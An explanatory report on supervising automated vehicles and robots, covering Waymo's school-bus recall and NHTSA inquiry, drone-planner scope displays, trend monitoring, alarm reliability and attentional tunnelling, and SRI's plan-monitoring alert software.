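Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the January incident, for at least one other reason. Waymo explained it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road for it.

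The filing attributes this decision to the software and mentions no remote assistant. If the cars sent no request, nobody at Waymo had a chance to correct them. Request-driven assistance has this gap by design, because a car doesn't send a request when its software is highly confident in a wrong decision.

Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The January car should have had the fix, and it waited for the bus until the assistant's answer arrived. A change that stops the software from moving off to make way for a bus might not stop it from doing so when a person tells it there are no active signals.

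Incidents continued after the update. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. An incident on 1 December, which the district described to Reuters in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, is stronger evidence. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). In an article included in testimony to the Oregon Legislature, an official recalled supplying seven school buses so that Waymo could test its software with two cars for four hours. The official said there were "another two or three violations" after the test.

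According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo maintained that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. It declined to suspend service near Austin's schools at the start and end of the day. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, disagreed, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. His figure covers the whole record, while Waymo's claim covers the cars after the update, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's, but one morning isn't enough to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass school buses.

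On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether a recall had fixed the fault. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The regulator will examine what caused them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published how many incidents it has identified.

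At least 14 of the Austin district's incidents came before the fix was complete, and the district had documented no more than nine others by late January. If NHTSA counted those 14, at least 15 incidents must have come after the fix to make up a majority, so some must have happened in other cities or later in 2026. Wrong answers from assistants could account for some of the incidents after the fix, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published a breakdown.

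Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could have happened between mid-November and March. The lack of citations is encouraging, though less so than eight months without a violation would be. The period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the car, report it and persuade the police to act.

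The NTSB appears to have released nothing further on the Austin incident by early December 2026, so only one word of the remote assistant's side of the exchange has been published.

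## A map that marks which events the automation can handle

The Waymo car in Austin requested help, but a vehicle can't request help with events its software doesn't represent. The supervisor therefore needs to know which events the software covers. In 2012, Cook and colleagues tested ways of showing this on a supervisor's map, for drones whose routes came from path-planning software.

### What a route planner covers

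A route planner searches for the best path from a starting point to a destination while avoiding a given set of things. Which events it can handle depends on what its designers put in that set. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) call automated planners brittle because they can weigh only the quantifiable variables that designers judged critical in advance. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had already warned in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that airline planning software often contains incomplete models of the world and can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate.

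Suppose the four search drones share a planner that reads weather radar, terrain heights and the drones' positions. It doesn't read airspace notices, which reach the control station through a separate feed. At 10:40 a thunderstorm drifts towards drone 2, and the planner reroutes the drone around it. At 10:42 the aviation authority declares a no-fly zone over part of drone 4's block so that a rescue helicopter can work there. The planner doesn't change drone 4's route, so the drone will enter the zone in five minutes while reporting normal progress.

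Only the no-fly zone requires the supervisor to act, although the storm may look worse on a map. A list ranked by severity alone could easily put the storm first. Ranking by scope as well moves the no-fly zone to the top, because it is serious and nothing is dealing with it.

The supervisor should still glance at drone 2's new route, because marking the storm as within scope would mean only that the planner has a response to storms, and that response can be bad. For instance, if the planner doesn't account for battery level, its detour could leave the drone unable to get home.

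### The four displays

Participants in the 2012 experiment monitored several missions at once. They had to triage events of varying severity, only some of which the planner could handle, and decide when to intervene. Cook and colleagues compared four ways of guiding attention to these events. The abstract doesn't describe the symbols they used, so the table below illustrates what each display might show our supervisor.

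| Display | Storm near drone 2 | No-fly zone ahead of drone 4 | Work left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callout apart from the map | A line in a side box: "storm, planner responding" | A line in the same box: "no-fly zone, planner not responding" | Find both places on the map, match them to routes and decide which comes first |
| Integrated into the map | The same words beside drone 2's route | The same words beside drone 4's route | Decide which comes first |
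| Integrated and categorised by priority | A low-priority mark on the storm | A high-priority mark on the zone | Judge whether the designer's priorities suit this mission |
| Integrated, categorised and adjustable to the task | A faint mark, if the supervisor has chosen to play down events the planner handles | A high-priority mark on the zone | Choose suitable settings beforehand |

Participants were fastest and most accurate with the two displays that categorised events. They monitored the adjustable display significantly faster than the fixed one, but configuring it correctly took significant time, which reduced its advantage. The abstract gives no participant numbers, times or error rates, so it doesn't show how large the gain was.

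The result suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding what to deal with first. Putting events on the map saves the supervisor from hunting for their locations, but both categorised displays did better than one that only mapped events. Location still matters once the supervisor decides to act. Cook, Smallman and colleagues (2009), in *Design and Validation of a Synthetic Task Environment*, note that changing a drone's route requires understanding a three-dimensional scene and many competing constraints, often under time pressure. A supervisor who starts replanning drone 2's route unnecessarily may have no time left for drone 4.

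It is harder to judge how much of the benefit came from marking scope. Cook and colleagues present the study as validating a new approach to conveying scope, but the categories ranked events by priority, which presumably also depended on severity. Participants might have done nearly as well with a display that sorted events by severity and left scope out. Comparing that display with one that used both severity and scope would answer the question, but the four conditions described in the abstract don't include this comparison.

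The adjustable display is worth its set-up time only if the settings stay useful for long enough. To use invented figures, if configuring it took a minute and saved two seconds on each event, the supervisor would save time overall after 30 events. The display therefore suits a long, steady watch better than a mission that changes every half hour. Ready-made settings for common missions would shorten the set-up. Settings can also be wrong. A supervisor who hides all the weather that the planner handles adds a filter to the ones already on board the drone, and won't see the storm when drone 2's battery becomes a concern.

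The choice between a callout and a map still matters in practice. According to *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for supervising groups of drones, many existing interfaces split information between camera feeds, panels of readings and two-dimensional maps, so supervisors have to combine it in their heads.

### What the 27 specialists described

In the same year as the experiment, Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles. An expert on unmanned boats and five people from a military test site reviewed a chart of monitoring tasks. Thirteen people from a commercial drone company then coloured in the chart with highlighters to show how people and automation shared each task at the time, and how they would ideally share it about 20 years later. Finally, eight instructors from a US Air Force training centre discussed what information a supervisor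 would need from software that detects anomalies.

The company's staff marked most current tasks as fully human, including everything a mission commander did. For the future, they gave automation a large share of detecting and assessing problems but wanted people more involved in choosing what to do, especially when events were critical. These answers are weaker evidence because the interviewers had asked the specialists to assume that one person would manage several vehicles, and had told them that some events would always be beyond even the best automation. The chart shows how experienced operators would divide the work under those assumptions.

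The specialists' reports about their own control rooms are more informative. Some wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers, circling important readings and noting starting values to see how far a reading had moved. A pilot trainer said it felt as if 90 per cent of training was spent developing and teaching work-arounds.

Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, got an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. In one flight mode, the Reaper temporarily prioritizes speed over altitude and then corrects itself, so the pilot can ignore the alert. But the same alert could appear when the speed lever in the control station was not fully forward, and then the aircraft would not correct itself. Pilots had to check several other displays to tell the two cases apart. Cook and Smallman note that the system already had the information needed to interpret such alerts.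 Adding "will correct itself" or "needs action" would therefore have required no new sensor, so this alert is a more promising place to mark what the automation can handle than the search for a missing boat.

The eight instructors wanted to see an anomaly's general type and severity immediately, but were willing to look up details such as its exact expected duration. The categorised displays in the experiment fit that preference because they showed the supervisor a rough priority first.

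### Watching trends before a limit is crossed

An alert like the Reaper's arrives after something has gone out of range. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, call this reactive monitoring. The supervisor waits for an alarm, works out its cause under time pressure and tries to fix the problem while further alarms come in. They drew on the 27 interviews and on visits in 2011 to an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas. People in that industry had supervised automated processes from control rooms for decades.

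Proactive monitoring starts before anything has gone wrong. The supervisor chooses a few indicators, forms an expectation such as "the process is stable", and looks for departures from it. If one appears, the supervisor predicts where it will lead and corrects it before it becomes serious. Starting early would help because a rare hazard suddenly demands a lot of mental effort from someone whose attention has drifted, as *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes for ground and aerial vehicles.

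Smallman and Cook first designed a small trend icon for process plants. A bar shows how far a reading is above or below normal, and a triangle shows which way it is moving. A bold outline means the reading is getting worse, and the fill stays grey until the reading reaches its alarm limit, so an operator can spot a reading that is still acceptable but won't be for long.

They then adapted the idea for a supervisor of several military missions. Their "Contextualized Trend Board" has a row for each mission, showing its schedule, risk, importance, main performance indicators and available courses of action. In their example, the resilience of a communications mission is falling and the display projects that it will become critical. Another column shows that weather affects the mission and that the indicator already accounts for it, so the supervisor has a likely explanation before opening anything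 else.

In 2013, Smallman and Cook were refining a prototype of the board with military specialists and reported no test of whether people supervised better with it. The specialists' approval would not be enough to show that it helps, because people in Smallman and Cook's earlier studies preferred realistic three-dimensional icons but identified aircraft and ships more slowly and less accurately with them. A realistic instant replay also made people worse at monitoring for changes.

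Designers also have reason to test how much a display should summarise. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, gave people two versions of a scheduling display for several drones. Those using the version built around locally optimal decisions performed better and had higher situation awareness than those using the more global version, without a significant increase in workload. The trend board is closer to the global version because it combines readings from vehicles and sensors into scores for whole missions. The 2010 result shows that a broader view can be worse, though the trend board has a different purpose and might still work well.

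Somewhat better evidence supports the simpler idea of warning people early. In a 2016 study, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one operator supervised five drones. The researchers marked each health reading as intact, as a warning if it was 5 per cent above or below its intact value, or as a fault. They also put all five drones' readings on one screen. The time needed to supervise one drone fell from five minutes to two, and operators took an average of five seconds to detect a fault, usually at an early stage. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the gain can't be credited to the warning band alone. Operators got no better at finding the source of a fault or at noticing that a drone had left its route. The route result is unsurprising, since the warning band applied to health readings.

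A trend display would help our supervisor with the storm. Drone 2's expected finishing time would get later and its battery reserve would shrink, and the display could flag both well before the drone was in danger. This could work even if the planner had no category for storms, because the display responds to the effect on the mission. But it would not help with the no-fly zone, because Drone 4's battery, speed and progress would all look normal as it crossed the boundary.

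Software that compares a drone with its plan would fail in the same way. In *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues designed a pie chart and a bar chart for a tool that alerts the operator when a vehicle departs from its plan. Such a tool would not raise an alert for Drone 4, which would be following its plan exactly. The plan became wrong at 10:42, and the supervisor can learn this only from something that compares the route with the new notice.

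The one disadvantage of proactive monitoring that Smallman and Cook list is that it depends on choosing the right indicators. If the indicators are wrong, the supervisor may take longer to detect problems because they are concentrating on other things. This deserves more weight than one entry in a list of pros and cons, because whoever chooses the indicators also decides which events the supervisor will be slow to notice.

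### When no system knows about the event

A display can't mark an event as out of scope unless some system has registered it. The map could show the no-fly zone only because the control station received a notice that the planner didn't. Nobody issues a notice for smoke from a campsite fire, so the map can't mark the smoke if drone 3 discards it. The 2012 experiment doesn't address this problem, because its participants triaged events that the displays showed them.

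Connecting more sources, as is usually suggested, would help with many events, including the no-fly zone. Weather services, airspace notices and other vehicles can all supply information that a drone's own software lacks, but each has gaps. A forecast covers too large an area to include one plume of smoke. If the authority announces a closure by telephone, somebody has to enter it before the map can show it. Many notices will concern other altitudes or times, and showing them all would make the relevant one hard to find. Software can rank alerts by how useful they are likely to be, but only if a source has reported the event.

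Another drone can be a good source if it differs from the first. If drone 3's downward-pointing camera misses the smoke, drone 4 might film it from the side. But if both drones run the same boat detector, drone 4 will discard the smoke too. Adding a drone with a heat-sensing camera or different detection software would help more than adding another identical drone.

If the control station can draw the no-fly zone on a map, engineers could probably send its boundary to the planner too, which would bring the zone within scope. Connecting the planner directly to a source is often better than marking events as out of scope. A scope mark is still useful while the connection is being built and tested, or when the planner can find a route around the zone but a person should decide whether the search is worth continuing. The marks would then be needed mostly for recent changes and matters of judgement,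 which are fewer than the events a 2012 planner could not handle.

Some of the missing information exists only in people's heads or in reports written for people. In a 2016 experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, a software agent recommended plans to someone managing several unmanned vehicles. By design, the agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. That rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, but the experiment illustrates a kind of event that a weather or airspace feed won't include. If the coastguard decides that the crew have probably left the boat, drones that look only for hulls are carrying out the wrong search, and the supervisor may be the only part of the system with that information.

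A display could give some help before any event occurs by showing which events the automation covers. A panel beside drone 3 might list boats as reported, obstacles as avoided without a report, and smoke, flares and people ashore as not covered. The system could show this list without knowing about the smoke, because the list depends only on what the detector can do. The panel could also show when the weather and airspace feeds last updated. The supervisor would then have a reason to look at the island in the video instead of relying on the drone's message that the strip was empty.

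However, designers can list only the gaps they have thought of, and people tend to stop reading a panel that never changes. The list is also harder to write for software that learns from examples than it was for the deterministic planners of 2012. Uber's test car had a category for pedestrians, so a panel might have listed them as covered, but the software never put Elaine Herzberg in that category. A panel for such software would have to show how often the software detects each item and under what conditions, which is harder to measure and takes longer to read.

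Scope marks could even make unregistered events harder to find. A supervisor who is used to seeing a bright mark on everything the planner can't handle may treat the unmarked parts of the map as safe. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2012 experiment with a few events that appear in the drones' video but aren't marked on the map. If participants with scope marks took longer to find those events than participants without the marks, researchers would have to weigh that delay against the time the marks save.

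## Alarms for stopped robots, and what happens when alarms are wrong

A stopped robot is one of the easiest problems to build an alert for, because the robot's software can measure that it isn't moving without having to classify events such as smoke, pedestrians or airspace notices. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) tested such an alert in the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*.

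### A beep and a flashing icon

Sixteen people used a map of a whole maze to guide a simulated robot to a series of goals as quickly as they could. They also had to solve as many as possible of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems that appeared at the side of the screen. The arithmetic stood in for the other tasks a supervisor attends to while leaving a robot alone.

In some sessions participants steered the robot directly. In others they placed waypoints on the map and the robot followed them by itself, though it occasionally got stuck. The researchers also varied whether a beep and a flashing icon signalled a stuck robot. They measured how long the robot stood still, either because it was stuck or because it had reached its last waypoint.

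Without the alarm, people were significantly slower to notice and deal with a stopped robot when it had been following waypoints than when they had been steering it. The alarm removed this difference. The average delays were no more than about three seconds, which matters little in a maze but could matter a lot for a car stopped across a junction.

Goodrich and colleagues explain that greater autonomy lets a person become engaged in another task. Someone steering a robot has to watch it and notices at once if it doesn't respond, but an operator who has just placed five waypoints can turn to the arithmetic and may be halfway through a subtraction when the robot hits a wall. The stop is also easy to miss, because in a brief glance at the map a stationary robot looks the same as a moving one.

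Alarms are less necessary when a robot can free itself. In the third experiment, some robots backed away from the nearest obstacle after they stopped moving, without waiting for a command. Goodrich and colleagues warn that a robot may do this when it isn't needed, which would reduce the benefit, much as false alarms reduce the benefit of warnings.

Vehicles have become much better at driving themselves since 2007, and many of their stops are now correct. The Waymo car in Austin, for example, was right to stop for the school bus. An alarm that sounded whenever a robotaxi stopped would go off at every red light, so the software would have to distinguish good stops from bad ones, and the alarm would again depend on the car's perception. An alarm for stops would also have missed drone 3, which flew past the smoke without stopping.

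### Warning the supervisor before a robot stops

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, tested an earlier warning for people supervising several robots. Twenty-two people, mostly students, watched simulated robots sweep back and forth across a map. Every five seconds the software made one robot veer 15 degrees off its planned path. Six seconds later the robot either stopped or returned to its path by itself. Participants could step in sooner by selecting the robot in a list beside the map and clicking a point on its path. A robot earned ten points a second on its path, five off it and none while stopped.

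Each participant supervised teams of three and six robots, with and without warnings, in trials of two and a half minutes. The warning was an orange icon that appeared in the list when a robot left its path. Without it, participants had to spot the deviation on the map. With or without the orange warnings, a red icon marked robots that had already stopped, so the experiment tested the value of earlier notice.

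The results cover 21 people and exclude one who chose to watch the robots without intervening. With six robots, the warnings reduced the median number of stops from two to zero, and people corrected straying robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, people reacted about one second sooner, but the number of stops did not change significantly. This fits the idea that one person can monitor three robots without much help.

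The warnings added only about 170 points on average, roughly 2 per cent of the 9,000 that six robots would have earned if they had never left their paths. But players could correct a stop in this game with two clicks. Avoiding stops would matter more to a farmer who has to walk across a field to restart a machine.

Participants also thought the robots were more capable when there were six. The total number of failures was the same, so each robot failed half as often. A supervisor of a large fleet could likewise think well of every vehicle while still facing frequent problems.

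With warnings on, more than half of the participants said they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One said that "it was much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Bahodi and colleagues conclude that alerts can make people lose their overview of the situation. Their evidence comes from interviews. The experiment could not show any harm from losing the overview, because every deviation produced a warning. Ignoring the map was therefore sensible in this game, but it would be a poor way to supervise drones whose software has no warning for smoke.

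Early warnings don't always help operators deal with the problem they predict. In *Predicted Failure Alerting In A Supervisory Control Task*, operators received an alert when the automation's planning was likely to fail. The alerts occasionally changed their decisions but did not consistently improve their performance. This may be because an operator told that a plan might be faulty still has to work out whether it is and what to do instead, whereas the remedy for a straying robot is obvious.

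### Why people overlook misses

The alerts in the maze and on the students' map were reliable, but those in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) were sometimes wrong. Ninety-six people monitored several automated displays that were correct 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer of its failures when their workload was high.

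They also caught failures about equally well on all the displays. A display that is right 70 per cent of the time makes six times as many errors as one that is right 95 per cent of the time, so it deserves more attention. But eye-tracking showed that people divided their gaze roughly equally among the displays throughout the experiment. Foroughi and colleagues suggest that people start with one level of trust for the whole system. If so, a supervisor with one old drone and three new ones may watch the old one no more closely than the others.

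Silence is harder to verify than an alert, partly because an alert gives the supervisor a time and a place to check. If a tone sounds for drone 1, the supervisor can open its video and see whether there is a boat. If there is no tone, any of the four drones could have missed something at any moment. The supervisor can find out only by continuing to watch the video unprompted, which takes time away from other tasks.

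People also get less feedback about misses. Someone who checks a false alarm discovers the error within seconds. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) points out that a person may not notice a miss until much later, if ever. The search supervisor who never learns about the smoke has no reason to trust drone 3 any less. In Tempe, the car gave its operator no alert while it was holding back its response to Elaine Herzberg, just as it had given none on empty roads.

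### Why false alarms can still do more damage

Misses are harder to catch than false alarms, but they don't necessarily do more harm overall. Dixon and colleagues use two terms from earlier work by Joachim Meyer. Compliance is how a person responds when an alert sounds, and reliance is how the person behaves when it is silent. In theory, false alarms weaken compliance by making people slower to act on alerts, while misses weaken reliance by leading people to check for themselves.

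Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this with 39 student pilots in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Each pilot flew one simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect alerts. A third group's alerts produced three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth group's produced one false alarm and three misses. The pilots with imperfect alerts knew which kind of error to expect.

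| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, while busy | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quieter periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

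Every group caught all the failures in quieter periods. The groups differed when a failure began while pilots were inspecting a target. Pilots who had heard false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real. They caught fewer than half of the failures, even though their alerts sounded for nearly all of them. Pilots with no alerts did much better. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 50 points is hard to dismiss.

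The pilots whose alerts missed failures behaved largely as the theory predicts. They looked at the gauges as soon as an alert sounded, and more often when there was no alert. This left them less time to search the ground, where they found 61 per cent of the camouflaged objects. Pilots with perfect alerts found 82 per cent, though this difference was only a trend.

Dixon and colleagues then ran a stricter test, in which false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance. The 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. For one group, the alarm sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. These students took 1.7 seconds on average to respond to a real alarm, while students with no alarm responded to failures in 0.9 seconds. They also followed the target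 less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent, apparently because they had become suspicious of the whole system and kept checking the gauge.

In another group, the alarm sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. These students accepted 5 per cent of the misses, whereas the false-alarm group accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms. Foroughi and colleagues found the reverse in 2019.

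Participants probably stayed watchful because the alarm was so often wrong when it stayed silent. In the group with misses, it was silent in 72 trials, and 32 of those (44 per cent) contained a failure. Participants had only one gauge to watch and knew beforehand that the alarm would miss some failures. Real alerting systems rarely miss so much, and supervisors have more than one thing to monitor, so the 2019 result is probably the better guide to what supervisors will overlook.

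Telling supervisors which kind of error to expect is cheap and may help. It didn't protect the student pilots when they were busy, though.

### What happens when a designer lowers the limit

Setting an easily reached limit for a condition-based alert reduces misses but increases false alarms. Wickens and colleagues note that designers have generally preferred such limits, which produce many more false alarms than misses.

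Suppose the four search drones each fly for 250 minutes, and software checks each drone once a minute for signs of trouble, making 1,000 checks in all. Real problems are present in 20 of these checks, or 2 per cent. The software sends an alert for 80 per cent of the real problems (its hit rate) and for 5 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong (its false-alarm rate).

The alert therefore catches 16 of the 20 problems and misses 4. It also goes out in 49 of the 980 checks without a problem. The supervisor receives 65 alerts, of which 16, or about 25 per cent, are real. In general, if *p* is the rate of real problems, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then:

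share of alerts that are real = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

If the designer lowered the limit, the hit rate might rise to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 15 per cent. The table compares the two settings and adds a case with the original limit in which real problems are ten times rarer.

| | Original limit | Lower limit | Original limit, rarer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 20 | 20 | 2 |
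| Problems caught | 16 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Problems missed | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 | about 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| Average time between alerts | 3.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Lowering the limit catches three more problems and adds 98 false alarms, or about 33 for each extra problem caught. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check an alert, those false alarms take up about 33 minutes of the watch, or 11 minutes for each extra problem. That time is worth spending to find a person in the water, but not to find a dirty lens, so a designer might set different limits for different kinds of problem.

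This calculation assumes that the supervisor responds equally well to every alert. A supervisor who acted on every real alert would deal with 16 problems under the original limit and 19 under the lower one. If the supervisor ignored more than about one in six of those 19, or reached them too late, lowering the limit would do more harm than good. The student pilots whose alerting system was prone to false alarms missed far more than one in six failures when they were busy, even though at least two-thirds of their alerts were real. In the 2006 experiment, 56 per cent of the false-alarm group's alerts were real, compared with only 11 per cent in this example.

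As vehicles become more reliable, real problems become rarer, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because it depends on how long the vehicles spend working normally. An alert that was tolerable on an unreliable drone can therefore become a nuisance on a better one. Changing the alarm threshold only trades false alarms for missed problems, or the reverse. Reducing both requires better evidence, such as a second camera that helps the software distinguish smoke from dirt on the lens.

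The same figures help explain why people trust silence. With the original limit, 935 of the 1,000 checks produce no alert, and only 4 of those miss a real problem, so silence correctly indicates that nothing is wrong more than 99.5 per cent of the time. A supervisor who reviewed ten randomly chosen silent minutes a day would find a missed problem only about once every three weeks, so few people would keep reviewing them for long.

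### When a correct alert draws attention away from something else

Even a correct alert can cause attentional tunnelling, which means staying on one task or source of information too long and so missing something else. Researchers have studied this by giving people a cue, such as an arrow pointing to one object, and hiding a more important object elsewhere in the scene.

In one of the original experiments, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, 1998) had eight civilians and eight military personnel look for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a small room. The participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. For all the tanks and half the mines, an arrow on the display pointed towards the target and turned into a frame around it once it came into view.

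In 10 per cent of trials, the scene also contained a nuclear device. The researchers told participants to report it before anything else, and gave it more contrast than the other targets to make it easier to see. The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but never pointed to the device, and people were less likely to detect it when an arrow was present. The loss was smaller when the symbols were tied to positions in the terrain than when they stayed in a fixed place on the screen.

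Part of this effect may have come from participants ending their search too soon. They reported only one object in each trial, so an arrow that led them quickly to a tank also gave them less time to come across the device. A supervisor who misses the device by stopping early needs a reason to keep looking, while one who misses it because the cue narrowed their attention needs a less absorbing cue.

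Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, again found that cues helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, and that the cues' reliability influenced these effects. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated unmanned aircraft with cues that were right either 100 or 75 per cent of the time. According to a review of that experiment by Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, the less reliable cues caused less tunnelling. But when a cue pointed to the wrong object, people accepted it as the target 40 per cent of the time. Making a cue more accurate thus reduces the danger of choosing the wrong target but may increase tunnelling.

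Warden's own three experiments give weaker support for tunnelling. Participants searched natural scenes on a wide monitor, through an augmented-reality headset, and while moving through a virtual landscape. They looked for an ordinary object, usually with a cue, and for an explosive device, which appeared in about one trial in six and never had a cue. In all three, people found the ordinary object faster with a cue but made more errors when the cue was wrong.

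People also missed the explosive device more often when the ordinary object had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments, or when Warden combined the results from about 120 people (*p* = .14). The combined estimate ranged from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more, so the data are compatible with no tunnelling and also with enough to matter in a search for explosives.

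Two features of the design may have made tunnelling less likely than in 1998. Warden's participants had to find the ordinary object as well as the device, so finding one did not end the search. In the monitor experiment, the device was also never more than about 7 degrees from the ordinary object in the participant's view, so a cue to the ordinary object brought people's eyes near the device. When a supervisor is watching several drones, an alert about drone 1 may instead draw attention away from another drone's camera.

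None of these participants was supervising several vehicles, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. If stopping too soon explains much of the 1998 result, a simple precaution would be to make looking at the other vehicles part of closing an alert. When the search supervisor dismisses drone 1's possible boat, the video window could show a few seconds from each of the other three drones before returning to normal. That would take perhaps ten seconds per alert, which is practical at one alert every four minutes but much less so at one every ninety seconds.

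## Software that checks a team's plan and decides which alerts are worth sending

The stopped-robot alarm in the maze needed almost no information about the task, because a robot in that game was always supposed to be moving. In most teams, whether an event matters depends on the plan. By 2003, SRI International, a research institute in California, had built programs called Execution Assistants that compared incoming reports with a team's plan and estimated which differences were worth an interruption. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes two versions. One watched US Army small-unit operations, in which a battalion controls 400 to 600 soldiers and vehicles. The other watched a handful of cooperating ground and air robots. Those robots could spare only a fifth of their processor time for control and monitoring combined, though robots now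 have far more computing power.

### How the software compares reports with the plan

The comparison requires a plan that software can read. Army orders were mostly free text, so Wilkins and colleagues worked with military experts to turn standard missions into templates. They listed 62 mission types and implemented 37 of them. Each template has a start time, an end time, usually a place or route, and rules for checking progress.

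The rules for checking a plan have to differ between missions. Suppose the plan puts a squad of ten on a hill by 7:00. If the squad's job is to observe a valley, one soldier on the hill may be enough, whereas an attack may need all ten. Averaging the ten GPS positions can also give a misleading location. If the squad is following a road round a long bend, the average falls in a field where nobody is standing. One soldier left behind with a working GPS would also pull the average away from the others.

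A report then goes through these steps:

1. A filter discards reports about units that don't affect the plan and reports that add nothing new. In a 90-minute simulation, more than 45,000 events reached the filter and 13,000 got through.
2. If the report gives a friendly unit's position, the software checks whether the unit is at risk of friendly fire. If it describes hostile forces, the software checks which units they threaten.
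3. The software looks up where the plan expects the unit to be and measures the difference. Timers run alongside, so the software notices that a mission hasn't started even if no report arrives.
4. If the difference exceeds a limit, the software estimates the value of an alert and either sends it at some level of priority or withholds it.

### Eight kinds of alert

Wilkins and colleagues sorted the possible alerts into eight categories. The examples below show how most of these categories could apply to the search for the missing boat.

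| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Violation of the plan | Drone 2 reaches the end of its strip four minutes late |
| Violation of a standing policy | Drone 1's battery falls below the reserve it needs to get home |
| New opportunity | Fog lifts from a bay that the plan left out |
| Adversarial activity | In the Army version, hostile vehicles approach a platoon |
| Projected violation, opportunity or adversarial activity | At its present speed, drone 2 will finish after dark |
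| Contingency plan | The wind passes the limit at which the plan calls for a shorter search |
| System problem | Drone 4 has sent no position for five seconds |
| Reporting requirement | Drone 3 sees a fire, which its orders tell it to report |

The last category is for information that may matter to the person even though the software can't work out how it affects the plan. Wilkins and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to report any murder or fire it witnesses. Drone 3 would have reported the smoke, even though it was searching for hulls, if it had been given such an order and a detector that could recognise fire.

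### What an alert is worth

Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the person make a decision, and it has no value if the person already has it. The value of an alert also depends on how much the interruption would disrupt the person. Valuable information is usually worth an alert, but a commander under fire may be better off learning about a delayed supply truck later. A reminder that contains nothing new can also be worth sending, because the commander may have forgotten a fact needed for the next decision.

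The software uses rules of thumb instead of calculating either value as a number, because a calculation would require a list of everything the commander might do and what each outcome would be worth, which nobody could supply for a battle. The rules either withhold a possible alert or assign it one of several priority levels, four in the Army version and three in the robot version. The highest Army level, "flash", is generally for threats to life.

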